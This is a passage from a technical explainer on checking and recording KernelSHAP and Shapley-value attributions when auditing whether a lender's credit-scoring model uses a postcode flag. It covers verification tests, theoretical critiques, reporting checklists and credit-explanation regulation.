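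Slack and colleagues also used the intervals to forecast how many more coalitions an explanation needs. Halving the desired interval width roughly quadruples the total number of coalitions. For different images of the digit 4, the forecasts ranged from 200 to 5,000 coalitions at the loosest precision and reached 20,000 at stricter ones, so a number that is enough for one prediction may be far too small for another. The later variance estimates described in "Too few sampled coalitions" suit KernelSHAP better because they keep the additivity constraint.

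### Swapping the background

Drawing a second random sample from the same comparison group tests whether the background has enough rows. If the main reason changes, the background has too few. Switching to a different comparison group tests how much a conclusion depends on the choice of group, so a change in the scores doesn't indicate an error in that test.

To look for a hidden feature, the auditor needs background rows where that feature differs from the instance and the other features take several values. For the applicant with long employment, existing debt and the flag, (0, 1, 1), the flag scored zero against long-employed people. Against the reference (1, 1, 0), who has short employment, existing debt and no flag, the exact scores are −0.2 for employment, 0 for debt and 0.2 for the flag. The model returns 0.3 for both the applicant and the reference, so comparing their outputs would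 not have revealed the flag's effect.

A single nonzero exact score proves that the model uses the flag, but zeros against several backgrounds are much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because 30 yes-or-no features allow more than a billion different reference rows. Swapping backgrounds also can't reveal whether the model uses a stand-in for the flag, such as the lender's branch column.

### A second method on the same background

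When a model has few features, the most direct test of the estimated scores is to compare them with scores computed from every coalition. With 15 features and 100 background rows, this takes about 3.3 million model outputs. The Python library shapiq records whether its scores are estimated. In a five-feature example in its documentation, the user allows 100 coalitions, but the output lists a budget of 32 and marks the scores as not estimated, because five features form only 32 coalitions.

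Permutation SHAP also works with any model. According to the manual of the R package *kernelshap* (2025), the exact versions of Permutation SHAP and KernelSHAP give the same results. In the manual's example, a random forest predicts diamond prices from four features, and the two methods agree to every printed digit. Both are exact with so few features, so their agreement confirms the calculation but doesn't test the sampling. The package's sampling versions also agree with the exact ones if no interaction involves more than two features. For larger models, a difference between KernelSHAP and Permutation SHAP shows that at least one is inaccurate, but not which.

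Tree SHAP can quickly calculate exact scores for models made of decision trees by using the structure of the trees. The auditor has to choose the variant that takes background data, because another variant uses the training counts stored in the trees and calculates a different quantity. Tree SHAP and KernelSHAP must also explain the same output, since many tree models produce log-odds internally.

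The comparison is valid only if both methods use the same background with the same weights, which the shap library's explainers don't always do by default. When the backgrounds match, the test detects errors from selection and sampling, but not an unsuitable background, because an exact calculation against (0, 0, 1) also gives the postcode flag an attribution of zero.

### Verified SHAP: proven limits for neural networks

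Neural networks have no equally fast exact method. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes bounds guaranteed to contain the exact score and narrows them step by step.

Their method sorts the coalitions into groups, each containing all coalitions that include certain features and exclude certain others. Within a group, the method calculates the least and the most that feature i could add to the output. It does this by tracking the possible range of values through the network, layer by layer. It then multiplies these limits by the group's total weight in the Shapley formula. For a group defined by r included and e excluded features, with s = r + e, this weight is

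1 / ( (s + 1) · C(s, r) )

where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r features out of s. Adding up the weighted limits gives a lower and an upper limit for the score. The method then splits the groups that contribute most to the gap between the limits, and repeats the calculation.

In the loan model, the postcode flag adds between 0 and 0.4, so its score against the all-zero row must lie in that range. Splitting the coalitions by short employment gives the exact score. The flag adds 0 in every coalition without short employment and 0.4 in every coalition with it. Each group has weight 1/2, so the score is 0.2. The coalitions don't need to be split by existing debt, which doesn't change what the flag adds.

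Boetius and colleagues tested the method on ten predictions from each network, with 100 background rows. They compared it with the shap library's exact explainer, which evaluates every coalition. The table gives median run times on a graphics processor with 48 GB of memory. A dash means the program ran out of memory or ran for more than ten minutes.

| Dataset | Features | shap's exact explainer | Verified SHAP, within 10% | Verified SHAP, exact |
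|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German Credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 s | 25 s |
| Credit default | 23 | – | 127 s | 133 s |
| Automobile | 25 | – | 81 s | 316 s |
| Steel faults | 27 | – | 37 s | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | – | 49 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 s | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 s | – |

"Within 10%" means each score is known to within plus or minus 10% of the network's output. This is imprecise when there are many features. If 60 features contributed equally to an output measured from zero, each would score less than 2% of it, and the limits would be too wide to rank them. For three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, the method didn't reach even that precision.

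Verified SHAP also found the exact scores for 64 patches of a handwritten digit in 34 seconds. The task was easier than it sounds because the reference was an all-zero image and many coalitions had the same value, which let the method finish early.

Boetius and colleagues compared KernelSHAP with Verified SHAP on the Mushroom, credit default and Automobile datasets. They increased KernelSHAP's budget until the processor ran out of memory and repeated each run 100 times, but KernelSHAP never matched Verified SHAP's accuracy. A single KernelSHAP run was much faster, but 100 runs at the largest budget took 346, 123 and 351 seconds, while Verified SHAP took 25, 133 and 316 seconds to compute the exact scores. This comparison favours Verified SHAP, since an auditor can estimate KernelSHAP's error from far fewer than 100 runs. Ten runs would take about 35, 12 and 35 seconds.

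An auditor can use the limits to check a KernelSHAP configuration on a few predictions. Any score outside them must be wrong, but if the limits are wide, a score within them may still be wrong. The method needs the network's weights, so an auditor can't use it on a scoring service whose vendor keeps them secret. The networks in the table were also small, with at most three hidden layers of 64 units. On the Mushroom data, run time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. However, changing the activation function to tanh, which is curved everywhere, raised the time for exact scores from 25 to 670 seconds.

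### Planting a known effect

An auditor can also test the explainer with an effect whose correct score is known. The wrapped model returns

g(x) = f(x) + c·xⱼ

where c is a number the auditor chooses. Coalition values of g are those of f plus those of the added term, and the Shapley formula is a weighted sum of differences between them. The exact scores of g are therefore the scores of f plus the scores of c·xⱼ. Boetius and colleagues give a derivation for linear models, following Lundberg and Lee, in which a feature's exact score is its coefficient times its deviation from the background mean. Adding c·xⱼ must therefore raise feature j's score by

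c · (xⱼ − background mean of xⱼ)

and leave every other score unchanged. This is a consequence of linearity, so the test rests on this algebra and not on experiments.

The auditor explains f and g with the same settings, resetting the seed right before each run, and compares the change with the formula. The auditor has to repeat this for every feature of interest. For a category such as "clerk", the planted term can be c for clerks and 0 for everyone else, with the share of clerks in the background data as the background mean. The term has to be added to the output that KernelSHAP explains, because the formula no longer holds if the library converts probabilities to log-odds afterwards.

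The table shows the result for four configurations of the loan example:

| Configuration | Planted term | Expected rise | Observed rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0, 0, 1), all coalitions | 0.1·C | 0 | 0 |
| Half the background flagged, two features kept | 0.05·C | 0.025 | 0 |
| Reference (0, 0, 0), only {A} and {B, C} | 0.1·B | 0.1 | 0 |
| Reference (0, 0, 0), only {A} and {B} | 0.1·C | 0.1 | 0.1 |

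In the first row, the formula holds but gives zero for any c. The auditor has added a known effect and can't see it, so this background can't show the flag's influence on this applicant. An expected rise of zero needs further checking when the background values vary. If an applicant's income equals the background mean, for example, a planted linear effect cancels out, but a nonlinear effect of income may still show.

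The second row shows how the test reveals L1 selection. The flag remains the weakest feature and gets zero, while the planted 0.025 is split equally between short employment and existing debt. Selection can also exaggerate a planted effect. In the model with 20 equal features of 0.05 each, adding 0.01 to a feature that selection had dropped makes it the strongest, so it enters the top ten and its score rises from 0 to 0.11. However, when the effect is planted in a feature that selection already keeps, that feature's score can rise by the right amount even though it includes a share of the dropped features' contributions.

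The third configuration lacks full rank. The program that eliminates C and takes the smallest possible coefficients assigns the planted effect of debt to the postcode flag.

The last configuration passes the planted-effect test even though its score is wrong. With its two coalitions, the flag scores 0.4 instead of 0.2 before planting, and 0.5 after. A planted linear effect is the same in every coalition, so a full-rank regression recovers it exactly, however badly it estimates the original model's interactions. The test therefore can't replace repeated runs. It also doesn't detect impossible inputs or a branch column that stands in for the flag.

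### What deletion scores measure

Developers often evaluate explanations by deletion. They replace the instance's features one at a time, from highest-scoring to lowest, and record the model's output after each step. If the output falls quickly, the explanation gets a good faithfulness score.

The result depends on the replacement values. Take the explanation (0.4, 0.2, 0), which ranks short employment first, existing debt second and the postcode flag last:

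| Replacement row | Output after first deletion | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The same explanation of the same model looks excellent with the first row and poor with the second. The test usually favours scores computed with the same background that supplies its replacement values. Slack and colleagues similarly warn that common fidelity measures depend heavily on how a method perturbs its inputs.

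Even replacing deleted features with values from the neutral row (0, 0, 0) doesn't expose the missing flag. Deleting short employment and then debt lowers the output to 0.3 and then 0.1, the fastest possible fall, because deleting short employment also removes its joint effect with the flag. Deletion uses only the order of the features, so the scores (0.35, 0.25, 0) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) get identical results. A deletion score therefore measures how well a ranking predicts the effect of one kind of replacement, which is useful when that replacement is a change the auditor cares about.

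### The tests side by side

| Test | Failure it catches | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Check the sum and the base value | Empty selection, mixed-up scales, wrong background rows | Any error that preserves the sum |
| Count zeros and refit without a penalty | Zeros caused by selection | Zeros caused by the background |
| List features that match the background | Scores that are bound to be zero | Effects that depend on another feature that never varies |
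| Check the rank | Scores that the coalitions don't determine | Sampling error at full rank |
| Count rule-breaking inputs | Impossible combinations covered by known rules | The size of the resulting distortion |
| Repeat with new seeds | Random sampling error | Errors that are the same in every run |
| Double the budget | Errors from missing coalitions | Selection at full coverage |
| Swap the background | Features hidden by one comparison | Columns that stand in for a feature |
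| Compare with an exact method | Errors from sampling and selection | An unsuitable background |
| Plant a known effect | Hidden features, selection, insufficient rank | Sampling error from interactions at full rank |
| Calculate a deletion score | Rankings that fit the chosen replacement poorly | Features that the replacement values hide |

### When exact scores disagree with logic

A configuration that passes every test may still produce scores that don't measure what the auditor wants to know. Joao Marques-Silva and several co-authors have built models for which even exact Shapley values produce a feature ranking that these researchers consider wrong.

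One line of work uses a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing those features at the instance's values guarantees the same output, whatever values the other features take. Numerical outputs can be allowed to differ by a small tolerance. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that contains no unnecessary features. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, a 2023 paper from this line of work, argues that Shapley values should agree closely with this definition if they measure importance correctly.

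Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give a counterexample with two yes-or-no features. With their free parameter set to 1/4, the model returns:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The instance to explain is (1, 1). Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees an output of 1, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. If all four rows are equally common in the background, the base value is 0.75. The average output is 1 when only x₁ is fixed and 1.25 when only x₂ is fixed. Feature x₁ therefore adds 0.25 when it comes first and −0.25 when it comes second, which makes its Shapley value zero. Feature x₂ gets the whole 0.25 difference between the output and the base value.

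*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a decision tree with four features in which the only irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. Létoffé and colleagues extend the result to yes-or-no classifiers with more features and to smooth regression models, so it doesn't depend on sudden jumps in the output. Despite the word "pervasively" in their title, they prove only that such models exist and don't measure how often models trained on real data behave this way.

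One reply is that relevance identifies what guarantees this output, while a Shapley value measures what moved the output away from the background average. In the example, x₂ affects the output when x₁ is 0, as it is in half the background rows. Swapping backgrounds also shows why x₁ scores zero, since its scores of 0.5 against (0, 0) and −0.5 against (0, 1) cancel out.

The loan model has a milder version of the same disagreement. Suppose the lender refuses everyone with a score above 0.4. Short employment and the postcode flag are together sufficient for a refusal, since they give a score of at least 0.5, so existing debt is irrelevant to the decision. Existing debt still has a Shapley value of 0.2 because it raised the score from 0.5 to 0.7. If KernelSHAP instead explains the decision, coded as 1 for refusal and 0 for acceptance, then against the all-zero row existing debt gets 0 and the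 other two features get 0.5 each, which agrees with the logical definition. But in the example by Létoffé and colleagues, explaining the decision still produces the disagreement, so recoding the output doesn't always solve the problem.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) anticipates the reply, arguing that if the two notions are unrelated, it is hard to see what the scores could mean that wouldn't mislead decision makers. It also cites an earlier justification of Shapley values, which says that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. That guarantee covers features that never change the output in any comparison, and x₂ changes it in at least one, so the mathematics is consistent. The warning about readers is still fair, because someone who sees a score of zero for x₁ will probably conclude that it didn't matter, when it alone fixed the output.

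### When the question concerns a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines a different use of the scores, predicting how the output would respond if a feature changed slightly. It considers all methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its scores satisfy additivity. It is linear if, in a model without interactions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's part of the model.

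Suppose someone uses a feature's score to decide whether a model's output rises or falls as the feature increases. According to the theorem, their accuracy on rising models and their accuracy on falling models add up to at most 100% in the worst case over a sufficiently rich class of models. A coin flip gives 50% on each, so the score guarantees nothing better than guessing.

A feature's Shapley score doesn't determine how the model responds to small changes in that feature. Suppose a model with one feature, income, returns 0.3 for an applicant with an income of $50,000 and 0.5 for the only background row, with an income of $20,000. Additivity requires the score of income to equal the difference, −0.2, whether the model's output rises or falls between $49,000 and $51,000. The general proof constructs models that behave as desired near the instance and adjusts them elsewhere to give the score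 any chosen value.

The theorem assumes that the feature is continuous, that some background data lies outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the model class can represent functions made of a few linear pieces. Neural networks usually can, but linear models can't, and a linear model's scores do identify the direction. Bilodeau and colleagues also analyse a simple family of curves, ax^n − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. Under their conditions, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction for 25% to 50% of the curves, so the problem also occurs outside the worst case.

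They then tested neural networks trained on real tabular and image data. They varied one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded how the output changed. SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting the direction of the output's change and at identifying features to which the output was sensitive. On simple tabular data, methods that use only the model's behavior near the instance could do better. On images, all the methods were close to guessing.

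Shapley values compare a prediction with the whole background, while these results also concern a question the values aren't meant to answer, such as how a 10% change in one feature affects the prediction. But people use the values for such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite work on clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' measured survival.

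Caraker and colleagues reach another impossibility result, for models trained on strongly correlated features. No feature ranking from a single model can simultaneously be faithful to that model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning it orders every pair of features. They stress that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values. So a configuration that passes every test can still give a different main reason after the lender retrains the model.

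To find out how a specific change affects the output, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model repeatedly with changed inputs. An auditor interested in income could run the applicant's record with 20 different incomes and compare the outputs. For the postcode flag, one more evaluation with the flag cleared is enough.

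## Choosing and recording the settings in an audit

An auditor can prevent many of these failures by making the choices in a fixed order and recording each one before calculating any scores. The auditor first chooses the question the explanation should answer, because it determines the background. The numbers of features and background rows then determine whether the program can evaluate every coalition.

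Suppose an auditor must find out whether postcode affects the lender's refusals. As in earlier examples, the lender refuses everyone with a refusal score above 0.4, each of the three marks applies to half of its applicants, independently of the other two, and the branch column always matches the flag.

### From the question to the settings

The question "Does postcode affect refusals?" can mean several things. If it means "Would the lender have accepted the refused applicants if their postcodes weren't flagged?", the auditor doesn't need KernelSHAP to answer it. Every refused applicant has short employment and a flagged postcode, with a refusal score of 0.5 or 0.7. Changing the flag and the branch lowers these scores to 0.1 and 0.3, so the lender would have accepted all of them.

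KernelSHAP is useful if the auditor also wants to know how much location contributed compared with employment and debt. The written question should name the comparison group, such as "How much did location raise this applicant's refusal score, compared with applicants from unflagged postcodes?"

The background then has to come from a population that someone else could identify. "Everyone who completed an application in 2025 from an unflagged postcode" is precise enough, but "the training data" isn't. This population contains four kinds of applicant in equal numbers. Our applicant has all the marks, and their exact scores against this population are 0.1 for short employment, 0.1 for existing debt and 0.3 for location. The auditor can also name a second population in advance, such as all applicants. Location then scores 0.15, because half of all applicants also have the flag. The auditor should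 publish both results and state which population each one uses.

Features that can't vary separately belong in one group. Here the flag and the branch form the group "location", which scores 0.3 whichever of the two columns the formula uses. If the auditor needs to know which column it uses, they can find out by running the model a few more times and changing only one of them. Those runs use impossible records, which is acceptable here because the question is about the formula, not people.

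Three features or groups form eight coalitions, so the program should evaluate all of them. With four different background rows, this takes at most 32 model outputs. With 100 background rows and a limit of one million outputs, the program could evaluate every coalition for up to 13 features.

The auditor has to set an error tolerance that suits the decision. Suppose the audit will report location as a factor if its score is at least 0.05. If location's exact score is 0.08 and the standard error is 0.01, the estimate would fall below the threshold about once in 740 runs. The tolerance has to cover the errors from sampling both coalitions and background rows. If the two errors are independent, the squares of their standard errors add, so standard errors of 0.006 and 0.008 combine to 0.01. If the auditor can't meet the tolerance in the available computing time, the result is "undetermined".

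Auditors should turn off L1 selection. If they have too few coalitions to do without it, they should label the resulting zeros "not selected" instead of "no effect".

The auditor chooses all the settings before seeing the audit's scores, because otherwise it's easy to keep adjusting them until the result looks right. A trial run on applicants outside the audit can show how long the calculation takes and how much the scores vary. The auditor then dates the plan and gives a copy to someone else, such as the supervisor. If a setting has to change later, the auditor should explain why and report the results under both settings where possible.

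### A bank explains why its forecast changed

Mei and Lin (2026) discuss similar choices for large US banks in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*. These banks forecast their losses for CCAR, the Federal Reserve's assessment of their capital, and for CECL, an accounting standard for expected credit losses. When two forecasts differ, risk managers want to know which changed inputs caused the difference.

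The features, or players, are blocks of inputs:

- the portfolio file, with data on each loan
- the economic scenario, such as the path of unemployment
- the models and their code
- business assumptions, such as planned lending
- adjustments that management makes to the results

The earlier run is the single background row, and the later run is the instance being explained. A single row is easy to justify here because the question is about the difference between these two runs.

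Each coalition is a hybrid run, for example this year's portfolio with last year's scenario and models. The Shapley formula needs a value for every coalition, so every hybrid has to run. A hybrid can't run if, for example, a new model needs a data column that last year's portfolio file doesn't contain. Mei and Lin also require each hybrid to make economic sense. If management approved an adjustment for only one scenario, the system might still return a number for it under another, but that number would mean little. They recommend combining such dependent inputs into one player, as the auditor does with the flag and the branch.

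Five players form 32 coalitions. The bank already has the two original forecasts, so an exact calculation needs 30 more runs. Mei and Lin prefer exact enumeration when there are few blocks. They consider KernelSHAP most useful when there are too many players to enumerate but any hybrid can still run. They also warn that feature selection or a penalised regression can change how the method divides the difference.

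With more detailed inputs, a bank can reduce the number of runs by considering only the orders that keep each group of inputs together. For 15 inputs in five groups of three, computing the resulting scores, called Owen values, takes at most 510 additional runs, compared with 32,766 for ordinary Shapley values. However, Owen values can differ from Shapley values, and they depend on how the inputs are grouped.

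The lender's modified formula, 0.1 + 0.6·A·B·C, shows how much the choice of groups can matter. Against the all-zero row, the postcode flag has a Shapley value of 0.2. Its Owen value is 0.3 if employment and debt form a group, but 0.15 if the flag is grouped with employment. Someone who had already seen these values could choose the groups that support a preferred conclusion, so Mei and Lin are right to recommend defining groups before looking at the results. Their paper describes the methods and the computation they require but reports no results from real forecasts, so it can't show how much the choice matters in practice.

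### A ten-item reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for anyone who publishes feature-attribution scores. They say it isn't a standard the research community has adopted. The table shows what each item could expose if answered fully.

| Item | What to report | What a full answer could expose |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model, explained output and instance | Log-odds scores shown beside a probability |
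| R2 | Features, groups and changes made for display | One-hot columns scored separately, or missing signs |
| R3 | Background | A reference row that shares the applicant's postcode flag |
| R4 | Rule for replacing absent features | Conditional scores that credit unused columns |
| R5 | How the program chose coalitions, and how many | Fewer coalitions than the scores require |
| R6 | Mathematical properties that hold or fail | Selection that gives equal features unequal scores |
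| R7 | Approximation, seeds and estimated variance | Large random error |
| R8 | A sanity check | Scores that barely depend on the trained model |
| R9 | One measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Scores that predict changes poorly or vary too much |
| R10 | Known failure modes that apply | Correlated columns, such as flag and branch |

A checklist answer can be correct but omit what the auditor needs. Sarpong and Commey fill in the checklist for a credit-risk model with 14 features, explained with an exact tree method. Under R3, they describe the background as 1,000 reference samples from the training data. A reader can't tell whether the sample includes a rare category. Sarpong and Commey also don't identify the rows or the software version.

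L1 selection has no item of its own but should appear under R6, because it can break the rule that features with equal effects get equal scores. Someone who copies the list of properties from a textbook account of Shapley values would miss this and could complete all ten items without mentioning the L1 penalty.

For R8, the researcher replaces the model's trained weights with random ones, or retrains it on shuffled outcomes, and checks that the scores change. In the credit-risk example, the cosine similarity between the old and new scores is below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Our loan applicant's scores against the reference (0, 0, 1) are (0.4, 0.2, 0). If a random formula, 0.2·A − 0.4·B, replaces the lender's, the scores become (0.2, −0.4, 0) and the similarity is 0. The explanation passes the check even though the background hides the flag. An auditor who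 can only send records to a vendor's scoring service can't do either version.

Infidelity is one of the measures suggested for R9. It adds random noise to the inputs, uses the scores to predict how the output will change, and averages the squared errors of those predictions. The result depends on the kind of noise, much as a deletion score depends on its replacement values.

The checklist also doesn't cover when someone chose the settings or how many others they tried. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the background is a failure only if the researcher leaves the background unstated or claims the result is the one true answer. That is reasonable for a research paper, but in an audit, a fully described background can still be the wrong comparison for the question.

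### What a rerun requires

To repeat an explanation exactly, another person needs more detail than the checklist requests. For the loan audit, the record could look like this:

| Setting | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version number and hash of the lender's formula |
| Software | Exact versions of Python, shap, NumPy and scikit-learn |
| Explained output | Refusal score |
| Link function | Identity, meaning no conversion to log-odds |
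| Background | All 2025 applicants from unflagged postcodes, with row count and file hash |
| Features | Employment, debt, and location (flag and branch together) |
| Replacement rule | Marginal |
| Coalition budget | All 8 |
| Penalty | l1_reg = 0 |
| Random state | None, because the program samples nothing |
| Number of runs | 2 |
| Spread of scores and ranks | No difference between runs |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one value, the order of the rows or the number format almost certainly changes the hash. Two people can therefore compare hashes to check that they have the same background data, but they cannot recover the rows from a hash, so someone still has to keep the file.

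If the program samples coalitions, the record should include the coalitions themselves, because the same seed doesn't always produce the same ones. It should also include their values, so that anyone can repeat the regression without the model or the applicants' data. In the loan audit, the value is 0.2 for the empty coalition, 0.2 for employment alone, 0.3 for debt alone and 0.4 for location alone. It is 0.3 for employment and debt, 0.6 for employment and location, 0.5 for debt and location, and 0.7 for all three. These eight values are enough to confirm that location's score is 0.3, but checking the values themselves still requires the model and the background.

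Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the results of several runs when an explanation involves sampling. In one of their configurations, explaining 9,000 predictions took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each. At that rate, repeating the explanation of one refusal 29 times would take about five minutes.

The record should give the mean and standard deviation of each score, and how often each feature held each rank. Someone writing a refusal letter needs to know how often the main reason changes, which isn't obvious from the standard deviations.

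*SHAP in Practice*, a textbook chapter on explaining credit models, suggests that a bank's risk managers ask how the developers defined the baseline, which library version they used, how retraining affects the order of the reasons, and how the system handles inputs outside the range of its data.

### Why a short list of reasons makes rank errors matter

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to explain credit refusals. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to disclose all the principal reasons, which must relate to factors that the scoring system actually used. It sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

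The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A letter can just say "length of residence". Because the letter names a few factors without their scores, the applicant can't see how close the next factor came to being included.

Suppose the fourth and fifth features have exact scores of 0.031 and 0.029, and the standard deviation of their estimated difference is 0.004. About 31% of runs will put them in the wrong order. Hardly anyone would notice this on a chart of all the scores, but in a letter with four reasons it changes the fourth reason, and the applicant may try to fix the wrong thing. Sampling noise can also put a feature the model doesn't use on the list, which would conflict with the requirement that reasons relate to factors actually scored.

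The commentary describes two acceptable ways to select reasons. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average and select the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below it. One averages over applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other over all applicants. In a traditional scorecard, which adds up separate points for each factor, the differences between the applicant's points and the averages are exactly the marginal Shapley values with those groups as the background.

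Employment and postcode act together in the lender's formula, so it isn't a simple scorecard, but the lender can still use the same two groups as backgrounds. The accepted applicants closest to the limit have a refusal score of 0.3. Compared with them, our applicant scores 0.2 for employment, 0 for debt and 0.2 for location. Compared with all applicants, the scores are 0.15, 0.1 and 0.15. Existing debt could therefore appear as a reason in one letter but not the other, even though the commentary accepts both groups. The auditor chose a different group from either of these for the postcode question, so the scores behind a letter may not be suitable for the audit.

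The CFPB used to have guidance on refusals by complex algorithms. Krieg DeVault, a US law firm, describes the position that a lender can't excuse a violation by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. On 12 May 2025, the bureau withdrew its 2022 circular on complex algorithms and a 2023 circular on refusal notices, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The commentary still requires accurate and specific reasons for a refusal.

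Another change affects which postcode question an auditor should ask. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that a rule effective from 21 July 2026 removes the parts of Regulation B that supported disparate-impact claims, which concern practices that look neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* points out that many state laws still allow these claims, and cites a Massachusetts settlement with a student lender that partly concerned AI models. It may therefore matter under some laws whether the formula contains the postcode, and under others whether people from flagged postcodes fare worse.

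Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act provides a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The explanation has to cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article doesn't prescribe a method, a number of reasons or a comparison group. The Act takes effect in stages, so an auditor has to check whether the right applied on the date of the credit refusal.

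Financial supervisors give little technical detail either. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) found in *Managing explanations* that international requirements for managing model risk are mostly high-level, and that only a few national authorities have their own guidance. They describe a paper by international insurance supervisors that suggests allowing complex AI systems if insurers also use tools such as Shapley values, but their summary mentions no settings.

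In the US, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 version in April 2026 and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank regulator, issued the same guidance as *Model Risk Management* (2026). No supervisory guidance appears to prescribe a background, coalition budget or penalty for Shapley values, and there appears to be no well-known published audit from which an auditor could copy these settings.

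### Who should choose the background

Research cited by Hwang and colleagues shows that an audited party can steer the scores by choosing the background data. The auditor should therefore choose the population and draw the background rows from it whenever possible. But an auditor may also have an interest in the result, so the lender should be able to propose a second population before anyone sees the scores.

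Drawing the rows requires access to the applicants' incomes, debts and addresses. Data-protection law may prevent the lender from sharing these, or the lender may not want to. Hashing the records doesn't always hide their contents. If a record contains only three yes-or-no values, anyone can hash all eight possibilities and find the match.

One solution is for the lender to keep the data while the auditor controls the random selection of rows. The lender first sends the auditor a hash of its complete list of applicants. The auditor then announces a random seed, which a program uses to select rows from the list. If the lender changes the list after learning the seed, the hash will no longer match. The auditor can't pick convenient rows because it hasn't seen the list. The lender runs the auditor's code on its own computers and returns only the coalition values.

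This doesn't guarantee that the list was complete to begin with. The auditor can compare the number of applicants and the share with flagged postcodes against figures the lender has reported elsewhere. The auditor also needs to check the returned values, for instance by sending test records to the model and comparing the outputs. With a very small background, the averages could reveal something about individual applicants, so the plan should set a minimum number of rows for privacy as well as accuracy.

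An auditor with no access to applicants can construct records from public statistics. These records work well for testing whether the formula uses the postcode, since the model returns an output for any valid input. They are much less suitable for comparing an applicant with the lender's other customers, who may differ from the general population.

If the lender insists on choosing the background itself, the auditor should report this and treat a zero score for the flag as inconclusive. An exact nonzero marginal score would still prove that the model uses the flag, provided the lender returned genuine model outputs.
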